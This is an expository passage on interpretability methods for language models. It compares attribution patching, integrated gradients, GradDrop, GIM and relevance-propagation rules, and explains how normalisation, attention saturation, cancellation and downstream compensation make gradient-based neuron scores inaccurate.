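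Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, blame noisy gradients for the poor performance of attribution patching in large models. Their experiments compare attribution scores with the effects of activation patching, but this comparison measures total error and cannot isolate the part due to noise. A comparison in *Matryoshka attribution* has the same problem. Arora and colleagues gave each method about 2,000 backward passes to select attention heads and MLP blocks. On four grammar tasks, activation × gradient preserved the model's behaviour almost as well as integrated gradients. On four arithmetic tasks, it scored 0.14 every time, against 0.91 to 1.20 for integrated gradients. A single gradient failed on arithmetic, but flat regions of the network could explain this as well as noise could, and an identical score on all four tasks looks more like a systematic failure than a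 random one.

Attribution scores can vary between prompts because the true effects vary, so this variation alone does not prove that the gradients are noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact patching effect of every connection in GPT-2 small for each prompt in a name-completion task. These effects varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and the gradient estimates added error to that variation. To measure that error, researchers have to compare each estimate with the exact patching effect on the same prompt.

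### How normalisation distorts large patches

Normalisation limits shattering in the theory above, but it causes a separate problem for linear estimates. Before each block, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual stream's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, common in newer models, skips the subtraction. In both cases, scaling the residual stream vector up or down leaves the result unchanged, so the gradient along that vector's direction is zero.

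Suppose the stream has two coordinates, currently (1, 0), and normalisation divides it by its length. If a target reads the first coordinate after the division, replacing the stream with (0, 1) takes the target from 1 to 0. The gradient estimates no change, because near (1, 0), reducing the first coordinate only changes the stream's length, which normalisation cancels. The gradient can also overestimate a change. If a target reads the second coordinate and the stream is replaced with (0, 3), the target rises from 0 to 1, but the estimated rise is 3. The estimate is accurate for small patches. Adding 0.1 to the second coordinate changes that target by 0.0995, against an estimate of 0.1.

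Nanda uses this to explain why attribution patching works badly on the whole residual stream. He had expected it to work almost perfectly near the final layer, where there is little more than normalisation between the stream and the output scores. The problem should be much smaller for single neurons, because a neuron usually adds a small vector to a stream with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in that many dimensions.

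Gradient-based predictions become inaccurate again when many neurons are changed at once. The exploratory forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* used attribution patching to rank MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model. Patching the top 100 moved the output score by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons, so the gradients contained a usable signal. The predicted effects were accurate for small sets of neurons but too large for bigger ones, which the post attributes to normalisation and interactions between components.

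Nanda suggests treating the normalisation factor as a constant when computing the gradient, which he considers justified only if the model doesn't use normalisation as part of its computation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that GPT-2 does use it. They removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models by replacing the varying factor with a fixed average and fine-tuning after each replacement. In the original GPT-2 Medium, three neurons in the last MLP layer adjust the model's confidence. Setting any of them to its mean activation made predictions worse, but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. A method that holds the factor constant would miss what such neurons do. Baroni and colleagues also found that holding it constant misjudged the direct effects of attention heads on GPT-2 small's output by 49% on average.

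Baroni and colleagues then tested whether LayerNorm was the main cause of attribution patching's errors on the residual stream. They used 480 name-completion prompts and three versions of GPT-2 small: the original, one without LayerNorm, and one fine-tuned for just as long with LayerNorm kept. Removing LayerNorm did not reduce the error. The error per layer was on average 0.026 higher than in the fine-tuned control, a small difference compared with the variation of 0.082 between layers. So in this model, the distortion that Nanda described is real but does not explain the poor estimates, and they suspect the other nonlinear parts of the transformer. Their test covers one small model and one task, and it patches the whole residual stream rather than individual neurons.

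### The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small

The other place where Nanda found bad estimates was the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP block. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and uses the same table of vectors at the end to score possible next tokens. Nanda thinks the first MLP block acts as an extension of the embedding, which lets the model represent a token it has read differently from one it is about to predict. Later layers then use this block's output where one would expect them to use the embedding.

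The block's output depends largely on which of about 50,000 tokens it received. A patch that swaps "John" for "Mary" jumps from one token to another, and the points in between may not correspond to any word, so the gradient at "John" is a poor guide to what the later layers do with "Mary". The block's output is also large relative to the rest of the residual stream, which contains little else at that point, and all the later layers lie between the block and the network's final output.

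For these reasons, a single gradient is unreliable at the first layer, which makes it hard to trace a late neuron back to the earliest ones. Nanda's result concerns the whole block's output, not single neurons, but first-layer neurons still have the longest route to a late target.

### Why averaging helps

If a slope is a steady trend plus erratic variation, averaging it over many points keeps the trend and cancels the variation. With *n* independent points, the typical error falls as 1/√n. In the folding network, the correct average slope is zero, and each individual slope is off by 1. The average of ten slopes at random points between 0 and 1 is typically off by about 0.3, and the average of a hundred by 0.1.

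Researchers average over different things, and the results answer different questions. Integrated gradients averages along the line between two states, which gives the actual change between them. SmoothGrad, which *GrAInS* (2025) includes in its comparison, averages over copies of the input with random noise added:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) × Σᵢ ∂f(x + εᵢ)/∂x

This is the slope of a smoothed version of the network around the input, not the effect of any particular patch. *GrAInS* found integrated gradients the most reliable of its methods for scoring input tokens in language and vision-language models.

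Averaging over prompts adds the least work, because researchers usually run many prompts anyway. It helps when the prompts share a mechanism. Wu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, two groups of sentence templates for the same grammar task relied on circuits with almost no connections in common, so an average over both groups would not describe either circuit. If the gradients have no common trend, averaging leaves almost nothing. In the photograph experiments of Balduzzi and colleagues, the average gradient over a batch shrank much faster with depth in plain networks than in those with skip connections.

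### Too few steps in integrated gradients

*The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) measured how many steps integrated gradients needs in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models used there to classify texts. Exact scores satisfy conservation, so any gap between the computed total and the correct one is numerical error. With the large version of BERT, the scores for more than 60 of 100 news texts came within 5% of the correct total in 100 steps or fewer, and the scores for 98 did so within 1,000.

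Some texts still had errors above 700% at 5,000 steps. The two results are compatible because Makino and colleagues recorded the first time the error dropped below 5%, and adding steps sometimes made it rise again. Along most of the line the gradient was close to zero, with narrow spikes at a few places. A finer grid of points may miss a spike that a coarser grid hit. Some of the largest percentages may also come from dividing by a very small difference in output.

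Makino and colleagues recommend increasing the number of steps for each input until the error is small. *XU-RS* (2026) chose the number separately for each of its 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that about 500 steps were enough for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but used 1,000 for Qwen, where the scores settled more slowly. Arora and colleagues used only ten steps for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

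Ten steps may still be enough for neurons, because all these step counts come from attributing the output to input words through the full depth of the model. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applied integrated gradients to internal layers of image classifiers, and 20 steps ranked concepts almost exactly as 300 did. Gradients may have fewer spikes when fewer layers separate the neuron from the target. Arora and colleagues cite Makino and colleagues when they call integrated gradients noisy in deep models. The BERT experiments show that the method can be imprecise, but they don't show that neuron scores get noisier with depth.

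Using more integration steps also cannot remove noise that is present in the exact average gradient along the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) examined an image classifier whose output barely changed over the last 70% of the line from a black image to the photograph. Individual pixels had large gradients on this stretch and accumulated scores from them, but the positive and negative contributions cancelled in the total. The scores still sum to the change in output, so checking their sum would not reveal the noise.

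## Why can an influential neuron receive a score near zero?

Besides noise, there are more predictable reasons why an influential neuron can get a score near zero. A function between the neuron and the target may be flat at the current activation (saturation). Effects along different routes may nearly cancel, so that a small error in estimating one of them wipes out the estimated total (cancellation). Later components may also make up for a change in the neuron (compensation), in which case even a real intervention has little effect on the target. Kramár and colleagues identified saturation and cancellation as common reasons why attribution patching misses important components.

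### Saturation

An early neuron can reach a late neuron at another token position only through attention, and attention is often saturated. An attention head compares a query vector from the position that is reading with a key vector from each position it could read. Each comparison gives an attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is

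weight = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where *z* is that position's score minus a constant set by the other scores. Suppose a patch moves *z* from 8 to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at *z* = 8 is only 0.000335, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.003, which is more than 250 times too small. In the opposite direction the estimate is quite good. The slope at −2 is 0.105, which predicts a rise of 1.05 where the actual rise is 0.88. Attribution patching takes its gradient from the run that receives the patch, so it fails when the head in that run already attends almost entirely to one position.

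Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One prompt pair asked for the country of a city (Barcelona or Beijing), another had the model complete a sentence about Michael giving a drink to Jessica, and a third consisted of two unrelated text snippets. They also used 120 pairs of name prompts and 100 pairs that tested the choice between "a" and "an". They always measured effects on the log probability of the correct next token, so the results concern the model's output and not a late neuron. In the 12-billion-parameter model, attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large effects on the output for the city prompts. Patching many of these caused large changes in attention weights, as one would expect from saturation.

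Their repair computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

estimate = (patched weights − original weights) · ∂(target)/∂(weights)

In the example above, this replaces −0.003 with the correct −0.88. The new weights for every query come from combining the queries from one prompt with the keys from the other. Patching a key allows a shortcut, because it changes only one score per query and leaves the other weights in the same proportions. For all queries and keys together, the repair takes less compute than two forward passes. It accounted for most of the improvement in attention components on the city prompt.

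The repair applies to queries and keys themselves, so if an early MLP neuron acts through a saturated head, its gradient still contains the tiny slope of the softmax. For connections that end at a neuron, Kramár and colleagues propose a similar correction, which uses the gradient to predict the late neuron's input and then applies the neuron's nonlinear function exactly. In the toy network without the direct connection, *z* = 3*m* + 6 and *m* = ReLU(2*a* − 1), so the gradient at *a* = 0 is zero. The corrected version predicts that the input to *m* rises from −1 to 1 as *a* goes from 0 to 1, so it correctly predicts that *m* rises from 0 to 1 and *z* increases by 3.

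Such corrections deal with one nonlinear function, but there may be many more between it and the target. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. This suggests that most of the error arises between the patched component and the target.

### Cancellation

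An approximation that is accurate for a neuron's direct and indirect effects separately can be useless for their sum when the two nearly cancel. For example, if patching a neuron has a direct effect of +1.00 on the target and an indirect effect of −0.95, the total effect is +0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.9975 = +0.0025, which is twenty times too small. A 5% error in the other direction nearly doubles the total, to +0.0975. This can happen even when neither route is saturated.

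Kramár and colleagues' repair, GradDrop, disrupts the cancellation. It does one backward pass for each of the model's *L* layers, and each pass blocks the gradient through what one layer adds to the residual stream. It then combines the sizes of the estimates, ignoring their signs:

score = 1/(L − 1) × Σₗ |estimate with layer l blocked|

The divisor is *L* − 1 because blocking its own layer removes the neuron's whole effect. Suppose the network has 11 layers and the neuron's indirect effect passes through just one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other nine gives 0.0025. The score is then about 0.10, twice the true effect. GradDrop therefore does not measure the effect accurately, but it makes the neuron much harder to overlook. It needs *L* extra backward passes, or (*L* + 1)/2 if the software reuses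 intermediate results.

To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. In the example above, this ratio is 20. For the three most important neurons that GradDrop recovered in the 12-billion-parameter model on the city prompt, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. The first two neurons fit the explanation well, since their direct effects were several times larger than their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so a direct and an indirect effect cannot have cancelled. Two indirect effects might have cancelled each other, but the ratio doesn't test for that.

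GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because a neuron's effects may cancel on one prompt but not on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single prompt pairs and plain attribution patching for neurons over a set of prompts. They also leave it out of their procedure for scoring connections, where the opposing routes already get separate scores. Both repairs can still miss influential neurons, so they add a statistical bound on the effects of the remaining neurons.

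### Compensation after a removal

In both failures so far, patching shows an effect that the gradient misses. But compensation by later components can make the effect of patching small too. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output *y* that is the sum of an early component *x* and a later component that depends on *x*. Removing *x* leaves *y* unchanged in two cases. In the first, which they call erasure, the later component always subtracts *x*, so *y* is always zero. In the second, which they call self-repair, the later component adds nothing while *x* has its normal value but supplies that value when *x* is missing. Later work often uses "self-repair" for both.

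McGrath and colleagues looked for these patterns in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured how much every later layer then contributed to the score of the model's top answer. When they replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two responses compensated for about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, and nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs.

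An earlier explanation was that models learn to compensate because they are trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for compensation.

Whole layers are large, and replacing one is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore replaced single attention heads, on ordinary text, in several families of models. They measured

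self-repair = change in the score of the correct token − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the model's prediction improved after the head's output was replaced.

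Part of the compensation came from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up what is left. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Another part came from small groups of neurons in the last MLP layer. In over 40% of cases in Llama-7B, a single one of this layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect. Many of the compensating neurons had been cancelling some of the head's contribution and stopped when the head's output was removed. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

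Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in a vision model depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

### Is the compensation already there?

Gradients reflect compensation only if it is active in the intact network. If a later neuron always subtracts 70% of what an early neuron adds, the early neuron's gradient includes that subtraction, and a researcher can separate it out by blocking the gradient at the later MLPs. The gradient does not include the effect of a backup that stays completely off until the early neuron fails.

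Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this with single MLP neurons. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation towards the activation they had on the opposite statement. At each step, they measured how much later units contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on after a failure should contribute a constant amount at first and then suddenly more. Instead, 68 of the 81 later units roughly followed a straight line:

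contribution = constant + γλ

λ is 1 at the early neurons' normal activation, −1 at the opposite activation and 0 halfway between them. The slope γ was negative for 52 units, which opposed the early neurons, and positive for 16, which passed on their signal. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

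Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent repair is the release of existing opposition. Their experiment is the closest of these to tracing influence between neurons, but it covers only one task. They also chose later units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other neurons.

Neighbouring layers can also oppose each other when nobody intervenes on the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with near 0 for unrelated vectors. When the researchers changed how much a layer contributed, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The next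 layer may therefore remove some of what an early neuron adds to the stream. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the compensation found there.

Other experiments found backup heads as well as reduced suppression. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads didn't reproduce the backup heads' response, so that response must also depend on other routes.

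The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three attention heads that help write the correct name to the output. The margin between the correct and the wrong name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding these eight heads at their normal outputs reduced the margin by a further 0.57.

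The backups were already partly active, and they responded more as more of the three main heads were removed. Ahmad and colleagues also found a linear response in seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit. So even these backups may respond gradually. But a backup's ordinary attribution score doesn't show this, because it measures the backup's effect on the output, not how that effect depends on the main heads.

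### Compensation inside the softmax

The softmax can compensate for a removed attention score even if later layers don't. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we remove the first position's attention score, all the weight moves to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. If we remove the first two scores, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

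This also makes gradients vanish. Let *sₖ* be the weight on position *k*, and *gₖ* the rate at which the target changes with that weight. The gradient for the attention score *aⱼ* is

∂(target)/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If all positions with substantial weight contribute equally, the differences *gⱼ* − *gₖ* are zero for them, leaving only positions with tiny weights in the sum. In the example, the gradient is zero because raising one position's score takes weight from another that is just as useful. The first weight is not saturated, since the softmax is steepest at 0.5. Computing the softmax exactly, as in Kramár and colleagues' repair, does not help, because the true effect of changing one score is zero.

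An early neuron may change several attention scores at once, for instance by changing the query. Suppose the three scores are 5, 5 and 0, which gives weights close to those in the example:

| Scores lowered from 5 to −5 | Gradient estimate | Actual change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| First only | −0.017 | −0.003 |
| First and second | −0.033 | −0.98 |

If one early neuron lowers both scores, patching that neuron correctly shows a large effect, but its gradient is close to zero.

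Edin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in every input they examined. It occurred on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. These counts also depend on the thresholds they chose for a substantial weight and a similar contribution. Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), leaves the forward pass unchanged but computes the gradient as if the softmax had a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. Positions with tiny weights then count for more, so the differences in the formula no longer vanish. At their temperature of 2, the estimate for both scores in the table grows more than fivefold but is still far from −0.98.

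GIM also treats the normalisation factor as a constant, as Nanda suggested, which removes the compensation that Rushing and Nanda found there. Where the model multiplies two activations, GIM halves the gradients, because the gradient counts an input's effect once through each factor. For example, 4*x* × 5*x* equals 180 at *x* = 3, but *x* times the slope is 360. Halving corrects this when *x* affects both factors equally, but Edin and colleagues concede that it is too coarse for a component that affects one factor more than the other.

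On a benchmark of circuits in four language models, GIM scored 2.13 on average for preserving the models' performance, compared with 1.56 for IG-inputs and 0.93 for the plain gradient. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. These tests scored connections between components by their effect on the output.

The softmax correction may not be the main reason for the gain. Edin and colleagues used GIM to score input words for Llama 3.2 3B on a question-answering dataset, then tested the scores by removing the words ranked highest. GIM's faithfulness score was 0.72. It was still 0.72 without the softmax correction, but fell to 0.49 without the constant normalisation factor and to 0.47 without the halving. The softmax correction helped more in some other models, but usually less than the other two changes.

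### When changing one unit is not enough

Researchers usually judge attribution scores by comparing them with single-unit patching. If other units compensate when a neuron is patched, a score of zero matches the patching result and counts as correct, even if the neuron supplied much of the target's value. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that attribution could miss neurons in this way without their evaluation counting the misses.

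Edin and colleagues borrow an example from Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would be fatal. Stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time suggests that both are innocent. The test correctly predicts the effect of stopping one soldier, but it is a poor way to find out who was responsible. Similarly, single-unit patching is the right test for someone who wants to change a model by editing one neuron, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how a late neuron got its activation.

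Using direct effects as the reference would avoid compensation by later components, but Kramár and colleagues point out that it would miss every neuron that acts only through others. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about single-unit tests, because compensation is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. Even when compensation greatly reduces the measured effects, it rarely changes which components stand out, although borderline ones may be misclassified.

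The measured effect also depends on the target. The removal experiments above measure effects on the output, after all later layers can compensate. For a late neuron in the middle of the network, only compensation before that neuron can affect its activation. An early neuron might change the late neuron a lot while barely changing the output, and patching would show this if the researcher recorded the late neuron's activation.

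Where units between the two neurons do compensate, the researcher has to change several units together. For two units A and B, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction:

interaction = effect of changing both − effect of changing A − effect of changing B

Heimersheim and Nanda's unit C is on (1) if either A or B is on. When both are on, switching off either one alone doesn't change C, but switching off both lowers it by 1, so the whole effect is interaction. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main heads together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing them separately. Ahmad and colleagues saw a similar excess in models where two early neurons carried the verdict. Changing both neurons by a small amount moved the later units by more than the sum of the effects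 of changing each alone.

Testing every combination is impossible, since even a shortlist of 1,000 neurons has 166 million groups of three. Gong and colleagues instead start from a set S of units that the researcher already considers important, and measure each other unit *u* twice:

score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

The number of runs grows only linearly with the number of candidates. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in *u*'s effect includes all of *u*'s interactions with the units in S, whether they involve two units or many. They also prove that without removing S, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and patching effect as an irrelevant unit.

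On the name task, Gong and colleagues' score ranked a backup head above another head 94% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model gave the right ranking 60% of the time, and attribution patching with GradDrop 67%. Gradients did nearly as well as the new score, at 94%, when the estimates from before and after removing S were compared. These results depended heavily on the choice of S. When other sets of three heads were removed, with similar damage to the model, the ranking was right only 40% of the time.

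These figures are for attention heads in one well-studied circuit. Gong and colleagues also compared their score with direct measurements of repair in twelve tests covering four kinds of mechanism. The rankings agreed better than chance in eleven of the tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

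## Do modified backward rules restore the signal?

Relevance propagation changes how the backward pass treats each nonlinear step, without changing the network's forward pass. It starts with the target's current value, called relevance, and divides it among the units that feed the target in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and repeats this down to the early layers.

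RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, puts this idea into attribution patching:

estimated effect of patching = (s′ − s) · ρ

The propagation coefficient ρ takes the place of the gradient ∂t/∂s. The cost stays at two forward passes and one backward pass.

### From shares to slopes

Take a unit that adds up its inputs, z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … If its relevance is R, input *i* receives

Rᵢ = (wᵢaᵢ / z) × R

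With contributions of 6 and −2, *z* is 4, and a relevance R of 8 splits into 12 and −4. The shares always add up to R, so the method conserves relevance. If the contributions were 100 and −99.9, *z* would be 0.1, and the first share would be a thousand times R. A variant called the ε-rule limits this by adding a small number to the denominator. Another variant, the γ-rule, favours positive contributions, which can make the scores insensitive to the target. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the plain version.

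The same formula can be written as Rᵢ = aᵢ × wᵢ × (R/z). Relevance is then an activation times a coefficient, and the coefficient passes back through the weight exactly as a gradient would, so linear layers need no new rule.

A nonlinear function a = f(z) needs a modified backward rule. Relevance propagation gives its input and output the same relevance, so the coefficient of *z* must be the coefficient of *a* times f(z)/z. This factor is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point (z, f(z)), whereas ordinary backpropagation multiplies by f′(z), the slope of the function at that point.

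### Activation functions

Llama and Qwen models use the SiLU activation function, f(z) = z × σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, so f(z)/z is σ(z). Researchers implement the rule by freezing σ(z), which means treating it as a constant during the backward pass. The GELU function in GPT-2 has the same form, with a different factor to freeze.

For a single SiLU, the two slopes give these estimates:

| Change in z | Actual change in SiLU(z) | Estimate from the gradient | Estimate with σ(z) frozen |
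|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 0 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −1.76 |
| From 2 to −1 | −2.03 | −3.27 | −2.64 |
| From 2 to 3 | +1.10 | +1.09 | +0.88 |
| From −1.28 to 2 | +2.04 | 0.00 | +0.71 |

Freezing is exact when the new value is zero. It also gives a nonzero score at −1.28, SiLU's minimum, where the true slope is zero. But for a change from 2 to 3, the ordinary gradient is better. The frozen slope depends only on the current activation and the origin, so it has no built-in advantage for a patch that moves the neuron to a value other than zero. Researchers have to measure whether it usually helps.

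With ReLU, the rule changes nothing, because f(z)/z and the slope are both 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. In the first toy network at *a* = 1, relevance propagation therefore gives *a* the same score as activation × gradient, +1, although raising *a* from 0 to 1 lowers the late neuron's value by 2. The scores still sum to the late neuron's value of 4 if we include the constants in the formulas: 1 from *a*, 6 from the constant in *z*, and −3 from the constant in *m*. Conservation doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the constants' scores can offset it.

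### The normalisation scale

Normalisation makes activation × gradient scores cancel. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4), normalisation divides it by its length, 5, and the target is the first coordinate of the result, 0.6. With the ordinary gradient, the two coordinates score +0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero because scaling the whole vector leaves the target unchanged. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this relevance collapse.

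For the vector (3, 4), the rule freezes the length at 5. The target is the first coordinate divided by the length, so the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the target's value. But the second coordinate does influence the target, since setting it to zero would shorten the vector to 3 and raise the target from 0.6 to 1. The ordinary gradient approximates this influence of −0.4 quite well, while the frozen rule misses it entirely. For the first coordinate, the frozen rule is more accurate than the gradient, since setting that coordinate to zero lowers the target by 0.6, exactly as the frozen score predicts.

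The rule therefore removes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair. It suits a researcher who wants to know what made up the target's value, but it can make the results agree less closely with single-unit patching.

### Attention

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors from different positions. If the attention weights are frozen, the output is linear in the values, and the ordinary gradient satisfies conservation. All the relevance then goes to the values and none to the queries and keys that set the weights.

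Arora and colleagues apply this rule when they trace neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list it among the available rules but do not use it on any model in their experiments. So "RelP" refers to two different procedures, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

### Halving the gradient through a product

Gated neurons need one more rule. A gated neuron's activation is

h = σ(g) × g × u

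where the gate's input *g* and the up value *u* are both weighted sums of the same inputs, g = Σ pᵢxᵢ and u = Σ qᵢxᵢ. With σ(g) frozen, the product rule gives

∂h/∂xᵢ = σ(g) × (pᵢu + qᵢg)

Multiplying each gradient by its input and adding up gives

Σ xᵢ · ∂h/∂xᵢ = σ(g) × (gu + ug) = 2h

The scores add up to twice the activation, a double counting that GIM also corrects. Halving the gradient at the product restores the correct total.

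Suppose there is one input *x*, the gate's input is 2*x* and the up value is 3*x*. At *x* = 1:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Activation, SiLU(2) × 3 | 5.28 |
| Score of x from the ordinary gradient | 11.83 |
| Score with σ frozen | 10.57 |
| Score with σ frozen and the gradient halved | 5.28 |

Without the half rule, the doubling would repeat at every gated layer on a path. A path through five gated layers would get 2⁵ = 32 times its proper weight, while a path that bypasses them along the residual stream would keep its normal weight. The scores would therefore favour neurons that act through many later MLPs, changing the ranking as well as the scale.

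Arora and colleagues also derive the rule from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If multiplying all inputs by α multiplies the output by αᵏ, then activation × gradient scores add up to *k* times the output. A product of two weighted sums has *k* = 2. Rescaling the input to normalisation doesn't change its output, so *k* = 0 and the scores add up to zero, which explains the collapse there. The frozen and halved versions all behave as if *k* were 1.

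This guarantee applies to scores that multiply each coefficient by the activation itself. Attribution patching instead multiplies each coefficient by the difference in activation between two prompts. These scores may not add up to the actual change in the target, because the coefficients come only from the original prompt, and the normalisation scales and gates differ on the other prompt.

Halving also divides the credit equally between the two factors, whatever their roles. Suppose the gate's input is 2*x* and the up value is 3*y*, where *x* and *y* come from different early neurons and both equal 1. The activation is again 5.28, and each early neuron scores 2.64, but patching either one to zero would remove the whole 5.28. When the target is a late gated neuron, an early neuron's score can therefore be exactly half the effect of patching it alone, even if nothing else lies between the two.

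With more than two factors, the scores from equal splitting depend on how the software groups the multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the factors 2, 3 and 4 receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. With either grouping, setting any one factor to zero would change the output by 24.

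To see whether this matters in a trained network, You et al. built two versions of a small digit classifier that computed the same function but grouped the attention matrix multiplications differently. The two versions' relevance scores correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at about 0.07 and −0.07 with the effects of removing single pixels. Integrated gradients gave both versions identical scores, but these correlated at −0.37 with the removal effects. The classifier had no softmax, whereas a standard transformer has one that prevents this particular regrouping.

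### Eight models on one task

The main evidence that modified rules help comes from the RelP study. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used three templates to make 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The second prompt in each pair swapped the two people's roles and left the other tokens the same. The target was the difference between the two names' output scores.

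They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and compared the effects with the estimates from attribution patching and RelP. They applied the rules for normalisation and activation functions to all models, and the half rule only to the Qwen2 models and Gemma2-2B, which are the only ones with gated MLPs. The table gives Pearson correlations with activation patching, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Each cell lists attribution patching first and RelP second.

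| Model | Layers | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
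| Qwen2-0.5B | 24 | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 26 | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching, but its scores correlate better with the effects of patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention in GPT-2 Small, where both methods do well. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's scores for MLP outputs are essentially unrelated to the effects of patching, while RelP's match them closely.

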